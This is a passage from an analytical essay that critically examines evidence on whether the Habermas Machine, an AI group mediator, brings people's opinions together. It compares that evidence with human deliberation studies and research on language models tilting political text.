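Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The LessWrong explainer calls these mediators untrained, while the paper says that the team trained them to write effective group statements and offered a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements that won. Both descriptions are fair, because the mediators had instructions and an incentive but no professional experience.

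In each round the five other members saw one statement by the machine and one by the human, an amateur writer with a financial incentive. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, endorsed it more strongly and rated its quality higher. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but the advantage in endorsement remained when the team controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

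The AI mediator may have been no better than human mediators at bringing participants' positions together. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the human's statement beat the machine's, and found similar convergence. They suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation itself, not from the use of AI. This counts against the idea that people move only because of something peculiar to a language model's prose. It also partly addresses a weakness of the opinion-exposure control, which had no critique phase. The human-mediator task had none either, so if its groups did converge, the missing critiques cannot fully explain why the control groups did not.

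The comparison has two large weaknesses. The rounds that human mediators won are not a random sample, because in them the human wrote something unusually good or the machine something unusually poor. Everyone in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, so no group had only a human mediator. A better test would give some groups only a human mediator and others only the machine.

Even a clean result would not fully settle the question, because the exploratory analysis compares how much groups converged, not which positions they reached. A human and a machine mediator could each raise agreement by eight points while leading groups to opposite answers. Similar convergence under a human mediator would also be compatible with homogenisation if the procedure caused it rather than the model, since people may move towards any text labelled as the group's view.

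### What participants reported about their own views

After each round, participants said whether their view had changed. They reported no change in 60.3 per cent of cases, a move closer to the group's opinion in 30.1 per cent, and some other move in 4.6 per cent. These reports are consistent with the small gain in the index, because people can move closer to the group without changing sides, and changes of side in opposite directions cancel out.

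Participants also chose which text best expressed their current perspective, picking the final group statement 66.6 per cent of the time and their own original opinion 33.3 per cent. If the two survey questions cover the same rounds, then in at least 27 per cent of cases a participant must have reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text to their own.

Participants may have preferred the machine's text to their own because they had written quickly and it expressed the same view better. A participant could read a paragraph on the long-term interests of the young, agree with every line, and recognise it as something she had always thought. Other explanations are more worrying. A statement that mentions several considerations can seem to express several different views well, or a person may have shifted a little without noticing and so reported no change. Participants also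 chose between only two texts, one of them a first draft, so preferring the newer one does not mean that it contained everything they cared about.

Tessler and colleagues offer further evidence that the statements moved people. The more strongly a participant endorsed the final group statement, the more closely their later position followed the other members' initial positions. The researchers take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But they did not assign endorsement at random. People who were already moving towards the group's view, or who were agreeable by temperament, would probably like the group's statement more, which would produce the same association.

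The evidence that critiques improved the text is stronger. In the main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64 to 68 per cent of final choices. They might have done so only because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then compared new statements that used the critiques with new statements that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. People were therefore responding to the text itself, though this result concerns endorsement and not whether anyone's position on the question changed.

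### Which side gained

About 77 per cent of rounds in the main cohorts (803 of 1,047) began with members on both sides. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the statements did not simply favour the majority. This limited conclusion seems right, because minorities would hardly ever have grown if the machine only pulled people towards the larger side.

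The raw percentages understate the majority's advantage. Minority members made up 29 per cent of a group on average, so far more people could have left the majority than the minority. If everyone had been equally likely to change sides, minorities would have grown more often than majorities. Minority members were about three times as likely to switch as majority members, according to a rough calculation that assumes one person switched each time and ignores neutral members.

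That ratio could arise without any pressure on the minority. If 70 per cent of a population lean one way and people's answers vary randomly between two surveys, about as many people cross in each direction, so the smaller side loses a larger fraction of its members even if nobody changes anyone's mind. Mediation is needed to explain only why majorities grew more often than minorities, and that difference is modest. Participants' ratings, recoded so that higher numbers meant more support for the initial majority, also rose clearly in all three cohorts. As Tessler and colleagues note, this shift is distinct from convergence, because a whole group can move one point in the same direction without its members coming any closer together.

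Critics of homogenisation predict movement towards the majority, but reasoned discussion would often produce it too. Four people usually bring more arguments than one, and they are perhaps more likely to be right on a factual point. The published numbers do not separate dissenters who moved because of an argument from those who moved because they were outnumbered.

### The majority-exposure test

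Tessler and colleagues tested one version of the pressure explanation. Each participant judges several statements on a question, and if most of these lean towards the majority, repetition might shift people's views that way regardless of the arguments. The team used a sentence encoder, a tool that turns text into a list of numbers, to place opinions and statements on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They calculated the fraction of each group's statements that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion, then checked whether groups with a higher fraction moved further towards the majority.

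They found no significant relationship (b = 0.058, SE = 0.07, P = 0.37), and concluded that any change was due to the contents of the statements and not to mere exposure. The estimate is too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, which is compatible with no effect, a slight movement away from the majority, or an effect more than three times the estimate. To establish that exposure does not matter, they would have had to specify in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and then show that the whole interval fell below it.

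The measurement probably also makes the estimate too small. When the team applied the encoder to participants' own opinions, its scores correlated with their stated positions at 0.64, and so captured about 41 per cent of the variation in those positions. Random error in a predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero, and recording only whether each score was above or below the median discards more information. Separately, the groups that saw many majority-leaning statements may have differed from other groups in ways that also affected how far they moved.

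The inference is also odd. If people change their minds because of what the statements contain, statements that lean towards the majority should move them further that way, since they presumably present more of the majority's case. A true effect of zero would therefore be hard to explain by either persuasion or repetition. A simpler explanation is that the effects were small and this test was too weak to detect them.

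### Persistence and pressure to agree

Participants rated their positions again right after the last round, within about an hour of the first rating. The virtual citizens' assembly met in three weekly sessions, but it took up new questions each week. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the changes lasted.

Experiments on other ways of changing political views give mixed evidence on whether the changes last. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had people talk to a chatbot that defied their expectations of its apparent political side. A single conversation produced short-term changes, but the main effects had gone by the follow-up. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), participants wrote or debated, some of them from the opposing side's perspective, and were assessed again two to six weeks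 later. Their stated positions had still moved, though by less than at first. Only debating from the opposing perspective left a detectable reduction in hostility towards the other side. Changes of position can evidently outlast a session, so it is worth testing whether they do after deliberation with the Habermas Machine.

Some participants may also have reported agreement because they thought the researchers wanted it, which is known as a demand effect. Participants rated their positions privately and never met each other, which removes most of the ordinary social pressure. But they could easily have guessed the study's purpose, because they spent an hour judging statements meant to win over the whole group and then answered the original questions again.

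*Challenging Partisan Expectations* gives two reasons for thinking that demand effects did not distort its own results. The first is that participants would have had to guess which of several complicated comparisons the researchers cared about, and in which direction. This hardly applies to a study whose tasks all centre on a group statement. The second is that, in recent research, telling people the purpose of an experiment left treatment effects largely unchanged. This applies better here and makes a large demand effect less likely. The opinion-exposure control helps only a little to rule out demand effects, because its participants never saw a group statement and had less reason to think that the researchers hoped for agreement.

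### Replications and reanalyses

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the convergence experiment with human participants, and nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the changes in position. The three cohorts and the citizens' assembly count as replications, but the same developers ran them all with the same system. The developers have become somewhat more cautious. In 2024 they wrote that the process "genuinely aided the emergence of shared perspectives", but in their 2026 essay Tessler and colleagues say only that the fall in division indicates "some amount of belief change".

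The data are public, and other researchers have used them for different purposes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) used the citizens' assembly data to compare methods of choosing which opinions to show people. It had to drop two analyses because the public version leaves out participants' political leanings. This omission would also make it harder to find out whether people on the left or the right moved further.

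A reanalysis in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the dispute over homogenisation, because it tests the suspicion that group statements win approval by being vague. Michiel Bakker, a co-author, also worked on the 2024 study. Dong and colleagues measured vagueness by how much readers disagree about what a text implies. For example, readers judge whether the statement that schools should teach everyone how government works allows a school to cover the subject in one assembly. If a proportion $p$ of their judgements are positive, the disagreement on that case is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for nine to one and 0 for unanimity. The statement's ambiguity score is the average over many cases.

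They applied this to the machine's statements on eight topics, using only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent. More ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more ratings of slight agreement or neutrality, while the share of people who disagreed barely changed. If vagueness weakens support without reducing opposition, a system that selects for endorsement may tend to avoid vague text, which would weaken the critics' account of how the machine gains approval.

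The result calls for caution because language models wrote the cases and simulated the readers. In the one test against human readers, on 20 invented policies about speech at American universities, the simulated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.48. Dong and colleagues did not repeat that check on the Habermas Machine data. Every statement they scored also came from the machine, so they could compare its vaguer statements with its more precise ones but not with what a human mediator would have written. They measured endorsement of the text, so the analysis does not show why anyone's position changed.

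*Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes a test that would directly examine how participants' positions change. Suppose the voting-age group ends with ratings of 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4. Perhaps everyone moved towards the middle and kept their place in the order, with Amira still the keenest and Ellen still among the least keen. Or perhaps Dev is now at 6 and Bill at 4. Both cases have the same final ratings and the same fall in the average gap. Conformity or mere statistical drift towards the average would produce the first pattern, while the second suggests that people reconsidered. Anyone with each participant's ratings from before and after could check which pattern is more common. Careless answers also reshuffle the order, though, so evidence of reconsideration would require more reshuffling in the mediated groups than in the groups that only read each other's opinions.

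## How much groups converge when no AI writes the statement

People often move closer together after an ordinary conversation, so only convergence beyond that can be an effect of the optimiser. The Habermas Machine study had no groups that simply talked. Other researchers have measured how discussion alone changes people's views, mostly before language models existed, and their results depend a good deal on how the organisers set up the discussion.

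### Small groups in Deliberative Polls

The largest body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, usually for a weekend, and send them balanced briefing papers beforehand. They randomly assign participants to small groups, each with a moderator who intervenes as little as possible. Between discussions, participants question panels of experts. Everyone fills in an anonymous questionnaire before and after.

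*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 of these events, most of them in the United States and Britain. The data cover 5,736 people in 372 groups, or about 15 to a group. Because groups discussed several issues, there are 2,601 group-issue pairs. The paper tested three complaints about group discussion: that it makes people more alike (homogenisation), that it makes them more extreme (polarisation), and that it pulls them towards the views of socially advantaged members (domination). "Homogenisation" here means any fall in the spread of opinion, whether people converged on the merits or through pressure.

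Luskin and colleagues placed every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined a group's homogenisation on an issue as

$$H = s_1 - s_2,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of members' attitudes before and after the event. $H$ is 0.5 if a group goes from an even split between the two ends to complete agreement, and −0.5 if it does the reverse. The average was 0.013. To picture this, take twenty people spread fairly evenly between 0.2 and 1. If one person moves from 0.2 to 0.3, another moves from 1 to 0.9 and the rest stay put, $H$ is 0.015, already a little above the average. Some homogenisation occurred in 59.5 per cent of the pairs, against 50 per cent if it were as common as its opposite.

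Participants changed their opinions a great deal, but the groups remained almost as varied as before. The average person moved by 0.203 on the scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

The evidence for the other two complaints was weaker. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45.4 per cent of the pairs, and the average shift was 0.022 towards the middle. Groups moved towards the starting views of their advantaged members in 45 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on whether the comparison used gender, education, income or all three combined.

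Luskin and colleagues take these results as a sign that people were mostly weighing arguments. They reason that social pressure would routinely produce all three effects, while an open-minded look at the merits would bring opinions together about as often as it pushed them apart. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess that everyday life leaves people's views too far apart roughly as often as too close together. The near-zero average could also arise if pressure drew people together while new information drove them apart. *Beyond Polarization* offers some independent support for the idea that people weigh arguments, since it links opinion change after deliberation to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, although the link depends on how one defines argument quality.

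Random error may also have hidden a little polarisation. When it makes a group's first average look further from the middle than it is, the second average will tend to be closer to the middle, which is then counted as moderation. With fifteen people in a group, the errors mostly cancel out, but what remains could still matter because the average shift was only 0.022.

None of the three measures tracks people who hold a minority opinion. In a group with twelve members in favour and three against, $H$ rises if the three drop their objections, and it can also rise if some of the twelve soften. The domination measure concerns women, the less educated and the less well-off, who may not hold the minority position. The results for these groups are reassuring, because advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further on each dimension taken separately.

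Deliberative Polls probably set too low a baseline for convergence under the Habermas Machine. Their organisers do not ask for a joint decision and they discourage shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues argue that where the goal is consensus, the task demands some homogenisation, which is "hardly surprising or informative". A human group asked to judge a joint statement, as the machine's users are, would presumably converge more than a Deliberative Poll does. Any extra convergence under the machine would therefore be due partly to the task and only partly to the optimiser.

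### The law of group polarisation

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected decades of experiments in which discussion moved groups further in the direction they already leaned. For example, people who mildly favoured gun control would favour it strongly after talking to one another.

The research began with J.A.F. Stoner, who asked male graduate students of industrial management how much risk someone should take in a range of situations, such as leaving a secure job for a new company with an uncertain future. Students first answered alone, then agreed on a group answer, then gave their private view again. Twelve of the thirteen groups became bolder. Of the final private answers, 39 per cent were riskier than the students' first answers, 16 per cent were more cautious and the rest were unchanged. Later experiments found that groups became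 more cautious on questions where people already leaned towards caution, so the direction of the shift depended on the initial leaning.

Sunstein gives two explanations. One is that a group leaning one way will mostly produce arguments for that side, so its members hear new reasons to go further and few to turn back. The other is that people want to compare well with those around them, so someone who thought of herself as bold becomes bolder when she finds that everyone else is just as bold. People also shifted when they learned what the others thought without discussing it, though only about half as far as they did with discussion, which supports the second explanation.

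That finding is compatible with the Habermas Machine's opinion-exposure control, in which people read one another's opinions and the group agreement index did not change. If every member of a group moves from 5 to 6 on the seven-point scale, the group has polarised but its index stays the same.

The contrast with Deliberative Polls is harder to dismiss. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* illustrates the expected size of the effect on a scale from 0 to 8, where a group with a median of 6 will usually end at 7 and one with a median of 3 at 2. That one-point shift away from the midpoint equals 0.125 on the scale Luskin and colleagues used. They found an average shift less than a fifth as large, and toward the midpoint.

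Sunstein himself noted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and he attributed this to the setting. Participants in a Deliberative Poll receive arguments from both sides, whereas in the experiments he reviewed, all the arguments came from the members. The mix of people also matters, since groups drawn equally from two opposite extremes move towards the middle. An AI-mediated group is somewhere between these cases. Its arguments come from the members' paragraphs and whatever the model adds, and most groups in the main experiments started with people on both sides.

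Sunstein's account also predicts that a group split four to one will drift towards the majority's view in any unstructured discussion, so the same drift under an AI mediator is weak evidence against the optimiser. Deliberative Polls suggest that briefing papers and expert panels can prevent this drift in human discussion. Nobody has shown whether they would also reduce the majority's gains when an AI mediates.

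Lone dissenters fare especially badly in this literature. Sunstein recounts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people matched lines by length, a task they almost never got wrong alone. When everyone else in the room, all of them Asch's accomplices, confidently gave the same wrong answer, the real subjects erred 36.8 per cent of the time. They answered in front of the others, a pressure that private ratings remove. Sunstein's *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* (2007) describes a Colorado experiment in which liberals and conservatives discussed global warming and affirmative action in separate groups, and both sides hardened their views. He adds that people with unusual or contrary positions rarely persuade the others. Minorities in the Habermas Machine study grew more often than this would suggest, but without human groups discussing the same questions, we cannot tell whether the machine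 helped them.

### Agreement on how the options line up

Discussion may also bring people together in a way that ratings of a single claim cannot show. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used Deliberative Polls to study how people rank three or more options. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed in one left-to-right order so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Take coal, gas and wind power, ordered from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Someone who ranks wind first, gas second and coal third fits this order, as does anyone whose favourite is gas. Someone who ranks coal first, wind second and gas third does not.

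Few groups fit perfectly, so List and colleagues measured how close they came:

$$S = \frac{m}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings all fit a single order. The three voters who went round in a circle over voting at 16, 17 or 18 had an $S$ of two-thirds, the lowest possible value with three options and no ties. It rose to 1 once the third voter's ranking changed.

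In the polls, $S$ rose after deliberation, with larger rises on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have learned most. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase. This pattern is close to the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer hoped for, and it shows that human discussion can give a disagreement more structure without reducing it.

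It is still unclear how this happens. People may have reached a shared view of what was at stake through discussion, or they may simply have adopted the ranking typical of politicians they identify with, which would produce the same numbers with much less thought. The effect was stronger among better-informed participants, which favours the first explanation, but List and colleagues judged learning by what people knew at the end, and some may have known it before the discussion began.

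A rise in $S$ can also harm minorities, because an unusual way of seeing the question, such as the concern about legal milestones, may disappear even while the answers remain varied.

### An experiment with AI before the discussion but not in it

The most recent evidence comes from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a randomised experiment with 1,173 people in the United States. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and its members included Michiel Bakker and Manon Revel, a critic of the Habermas Machine. Each participant considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some Medicaid recipients to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

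Participants read a short factual introduction and rated their position from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some watched an irrelevant video. Others wrote down their view, what they knew and did not know, and how an opponent might argue. The rest discussed the same points in a chat with a language model instructed to ask questions and avoid persuading anyone. After a second rating, participants held a ten-minute live text discussion, with no AI present, in groups of three whose members had all done the same activity. They then rated their position a third time.

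The main result was that groups scored somewhat higher on discussion quality after reflecting with the AI. A language model scored each message for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments, using an index that political scientists had based on Habermas's discourse ethics. About 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the median group in the video condition, and the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference.

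For convergence, the team measured the gap between the two most extreme members of each group.

| Before the discussion | Average movement before the discussion | Average movement from first rating to last | Narrowing of the gap during the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Written reflection | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Reflection with AI | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

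The gap narrowed in all three conditions, including the one in which nobody had used an AI. Groups of three strangers typed to each other for ten minutes and moved closer together without any group statement, reward model or election. Individuals also moved by about the same total amount whatever they had done beforehand, but those who had talked to the AI moved more before the discussion and less during it.

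The published statistics do not establish the paper's claim that convergence was strongest after reflection with the AI, or its suggestion that such reflection may prepare people for "deeper consensus". Each p-value tests whether the gap narrowed within one condition, and none compares the narrowing between conditions. The p-value for the video condition (0.008) implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the AI condition was about as noisy, the difference of 0.19 points between the two conditions has a standard error of about 0.20, and chance could easily produce it.

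The measured narrowing also depends on its starting point, which was the second rating, taken after the seven minutes of reflection. Written reflection had left people slightly more extreme than the video had, which gave them more room to move back toward the middle. The AI had prompted more people to change their rating before the discussion, but the paper does not report whether this widened or narrowed the gaps. If it widened them, a larger narrowing later could partly undo that.

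Regression to the mean may explain some of the narrowing in all three conditions. The team built most groups to include at least one supporter and one opponent, judging by the first rating. Some people will have landed on one side partly by chance, for instance through a hasty answer, and would tend to move back when they answered afresh. If everyone had answered afresh at the second rating, most of this correction would have happened before the discussion and would not count towards the narrowing. But only 17 per cent of those who watched the video changed their score at the second rating. If the rest were repeating their first answer, their errors lasted until the discussion and could fade during it. Someone at 1 or 7 can also only move inwards, which adds to the problem. The experiment had no condition in which people waited ten minutes and rated again without talking, which would have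 shown how much of the narrowing to subtract.

A further result suggests that regression does not explain all of the convergence. Regression alone would have made people's ratings less extreme, but in groups that began with both sides present, the average distance from the neutral point hardly changed during the discussion (1.92 before and 1.96 after, out of a possible 3). Some people must have moved away from neutral while others moved towards it, or people must have switched sides. In groups where everyone started on the same side, the average distance rose from 2.08 to 2.39, much as Sunstein would have predicted. A one-sided group can converge when its most hesitant member becomes as convinced as the rest, so the overall averages probably reflect both compromise and hardening of views.

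### Why the figures do not line up

It is tempting to set these results beside the Habermas Machine's and subtract. The measures do not allow it.

| | Habermas Machine, main cohorts | Deliberative Polls | Self-reflection experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of group | Up to 5 | About 15 | 3 |
| Country | United Kingdom | Mostly United States and Britain | United States |
| Members' task | Judge and criticise a joint statement | Talk and question experts | Ten minutes of live text chat |
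| Measure | Agreement index, 0 to 100 | Standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Gap between extreme members, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Average convergence | 5.9 to 9.3 points | 0.013 | 0.37 to 0.56 points |

The three measures can't be converted into one another, because they are sensitive to different people. The index is sensitive to people near the middle who switch sides, while the gap depends only on the most extreme members. If Dev moves from 3 to 5 in the voting-age group, the index rises by 40 points, but the gap between the extremes stays at 5 because Amira (at 7) and Ellen (at 2) have not moved. The standard deviation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by 0.03. If Ellen moves from 2 to 3 instead, the index does not change, the gap narrows by 1 point, and the standard deviation falls by 0.04.

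Group size also affects the index. In a group of three with no neutral members, one dissenter joining the other two raises the index by 67 points, from 33 to 100, while the same switch in a group of five raises it by 40. The questions differ too, and British participants considering several topics in an hour may have held their opinions more or less firmly than Americans considering Medicaid.

A matched comparison would give the same questions, the same group size and the same amount of time to people from one population. Organisers would form the groups from initial ratings first and only then decide at random what each group does, so that regression to the mean affects every condition equally. Five conditions would be enough to separate the main explanations:

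- members rate their positions twice and have no contact;
- members discuss the question live and write nothing together;
- a human mediator drafts a joint statement from private opinions and critiques;
- a language model does the same job and offers its first draft, without selection;
- the full machine selects drafts for predicted endorsement.

Comparing the full machine with the unselected first draft would isolate the optimiser's effect. Comparing the first draft with the human mediator's would show the effect of using a language model as the writer, and comparing the human mediator with no contact would show what the procedure does by itself. The live discussion would show whether people would have converged just as much by talking. *America in One Room*, a weekend event in the United States, already had part of this design. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote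 to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that more than 500 voters took part and that a control group answered the same questions before and after.

Researchers would also need to publish each person's ratings, so that others could calculate all three measures and compare how often members of the initial minority and the majority moved. And they would need far more groups than anyone has recruited so far. If group results vary as much as the p-value from the video condition implies, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two conditions would require roughly 1,000 groups in each. A half-point difference would require about 160 in each.

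## Convergence across groups that share the same model

If the five members of one group move closer together, one may have persuaded the others, a dissenter may have given in, or someone may have corrected a careless first answer. These causes depend on who is in the group, so across many groups they should often shift opinion in different directions. When dozens of groups that never met all move towards the same answer, the cause is probably something they share. It may be a good argument that occurs to somebody in most groups. It may also be the language model that wrote every statement they read, because even a slight bias in its wording would push all the groups the same way.

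When one model mediates for every group, its errors don't cancel out across groups. Suppose 40 groups each have a different human mediator, and each mediator tilts the result by about six percentage points in a direction of their own. The tilts mostly offset one another, so the average across all groups will typically be off by about one point. If one model with a six-point tilt mediates for all 40, the average is off by six points, and adding more groups doesn't reduce the error. A minority that one human mediator treats unfairly may do better with another, but a shared model that treats it unfairly does so in every group.

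Groups drawn from one population also tend to share its majority view, which complicates the comparison. Suppose 60 per cent of people favour a policy, nobody is neutral, and organisers form groups of five at random. About 68 per cent of the groups will have a majority in favour. If every dissenter then gave in to their group's majority, overall support would rise from 60 to 68 per cent, even though neither the arguments nor the model favoured that side.

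### The virtual citizens' assembly

Tessler and colleagues could compare separate groups because they also ran a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding phase, and participants followed the same procedure as in the main experiments.

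Every group considered the same nine questions, on immigration, the retirement age, the prison population, Brexit, climate change, free childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet. Agreement within groups rose, as it had in the main cohorts. In exploratory analyses, the team found some evidence that participants across the groups had moved in the same direction on five of the questions.

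| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | P < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | P < 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | P < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | P < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | P < 0.05 |

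Views on Brexit did not change. On free childcare from birth, opposition rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant (P = 0.156).

The evidence is strongest for the first two shifts. Both have P-values below about 0.006, the threshold that a common correction for multiple tests would set for nine questions. Tessler and colleagues call the evidence for the other three more marginal.

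Majorities within groups could explain the rises on the minimum wage and net zero, which are smaller than the rough calculation above would allow, but they are a poor explanation for the shift on asylum. Only 39 per cent supported easier entry at the start, so unless a great many people were neutral, a minority position became a narrow majority.

All five shifts were also towards agreeing with the proposition on the questionnaire. The British left tends to support four of the propositions, but the fifth, on national pride, is more typical of the right, so a simple political slant does not fit perfectly. A general drift towards agreement would fit better, although the childcare result, if real, goes the other way. The assembly had no groups that thought about the same questions for an hour without the machine, so it cannot show how much of the movement would have happened anyway.

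### The test for a lean in the model

According to the *Science* summary, the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". This claim rests on one regression. Tessler and colleagues adapted the majority-exposure test from the main cohorts, again using a sentence encoder to score each text's stance. For each group and question, they calculated an "agree bias", the fraction of the group's statements that fell on the agree side of its median opinion. If the model's bias was shifting people's views, groups with a higher agree bias should have had more members who moved towards agreeing.

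The estimated slope was positive but not significant (b = 0.11, SE = 0.07, P = 0.152). The reported t-value of 1.44 implies an unrounded standard error nearer 0.076, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.04 to 0.26. If the slope is in shares of group members, the share of a group that moved towards agreement was an estimated 11 percentage points higher when all its statements leaned that way than when none did, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to 26 points.

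For comparison, the five shifts averaged 11 points. Going from an even balance to every statement leaning towards "agree" would be a move of half the scale's range, which at the upper end of the interval could have shifted opinion by 13 points, more than the observed shift on three of the five questions. If three-quarters of the statements leaned towards "agree", the upper end would be about 6.5 points, enough to account for the whole rise on net zero and most of the rise on the minimum wage. By a standard calculation, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a slope only if the slope was at least about 0.21.

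The test's main weakness is that a regression relies on differences between groups, and a larger sample would not fix this. If the model leaned the same way by a similar amount in every group, there would be little difference to detect, and the common shift would become part of the regression's constant term. The test is therefore worst at finding a shared lean, which is exactly what critics fear.

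The encoder also measures which side a statement takes, but gives little information about how well it argues for that side. A draft on prison sentencing could match the group's median position and still give two vivid reasons for shorter sentences and one weak reason against them. To detect this kind of slant, researchers could randomly assign groups discussing the same question to different mediators, including a model instructed to lean the other way. If the groups' final positions varied with the mediator, the mediators' text would be the cause.

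### How language models tilt political text

Researchers can test outside a deliberation whether language models shift the stance of political text when they rewrite it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn the arguments into posts or to improve the posts, and explicitly told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the rewritten text's score minus the original's. The main analysis excluded rewrites that switched sides, since a user would be unlikely to post them.

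Every model introduced a bias on most or all topics. Google's gemma-3-12b-it, which the team used for its later simulations, pushed posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so this looks more like a tendency to make text more affirmative than a party preference. That tendency would also fit the assembly's five shifts towards "agree", although the Habermas Machine used a different, older model.

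Models from different companies tended to lean in similar directions, which makes repeating the process with another company's model a less effective check on a mediator's result. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), developers increasingly use existing models to generate training data for new ones, which could make their biases more alike. Asking a model for its opinion doesn't reliably reveal the bias it introduces either. The correlation between the opinions models expressed directly and the biases they introduced was only 0.41, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions.

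Human readers are a useful check because classifiers can misread text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used them in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced an alternative version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their view. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had produced.

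Readers judged the AI-assisted writers to be 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities measured. The text became both more uniform and more opinionated, whereas critics of AI mediation usually expect homogenised text to be bland and moderate. All three models distorted readers' impressions in largely the same directions.

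The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. People can sincerely adopt a text that gives others a distorted idea of what they think. This is a reason for caution about the finding that Habermas Machine participants usually chose the group statement over their own paragraph as the best expression of their view.

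A short instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Röttger and colleagues reduced it more with reward models trained to pick less distorting versions, but writers were less willing to accept those versions. If the same trade-off holds for group statements, a mediator that selects drafts by predicted endorsement would tend to reject the more faithful ones. In another experiment, AI writing persuaded readers more when it was more distorted. None of these experiments involved a group statement, so they show how mediation could tilt opinion but not that it did.

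### How a small tilt can grow in a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked what happens when people keep reading one another's AI-edited posts. They adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an innate opinion between 0 and 1 and then repeatedly takes a weighted average of that opinion and the opinions they see around them:

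$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t)).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight $i$ gives to person $j$. Person $i$'s stubbornness, $\lambda_i$, is the weight they keep on their innate opinion. The function $f$ is the AI's edit, which turns $j$'s opinion into the version others see. Without AI, $f$ leaves opinions unchanged.

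In the simplest version, the edit pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point $\nu$, which the AI treats as neutral:

$$f(x) = m x + (1-m)\nu.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.9 and $\nu$ is 0.8, so that the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The population starts with an average opinion of 0.45, slightly against. The one-off bias, meaning the average change if the AI edited everyone's innate opinion once, is a tenth of the distance from 0.45 to 0.8, or 0.035. With stubbornness at 0.3 and everyone's total influence on others equal, the average then moves as follows:

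| Step | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.500 |
| Long run | 0.516 |

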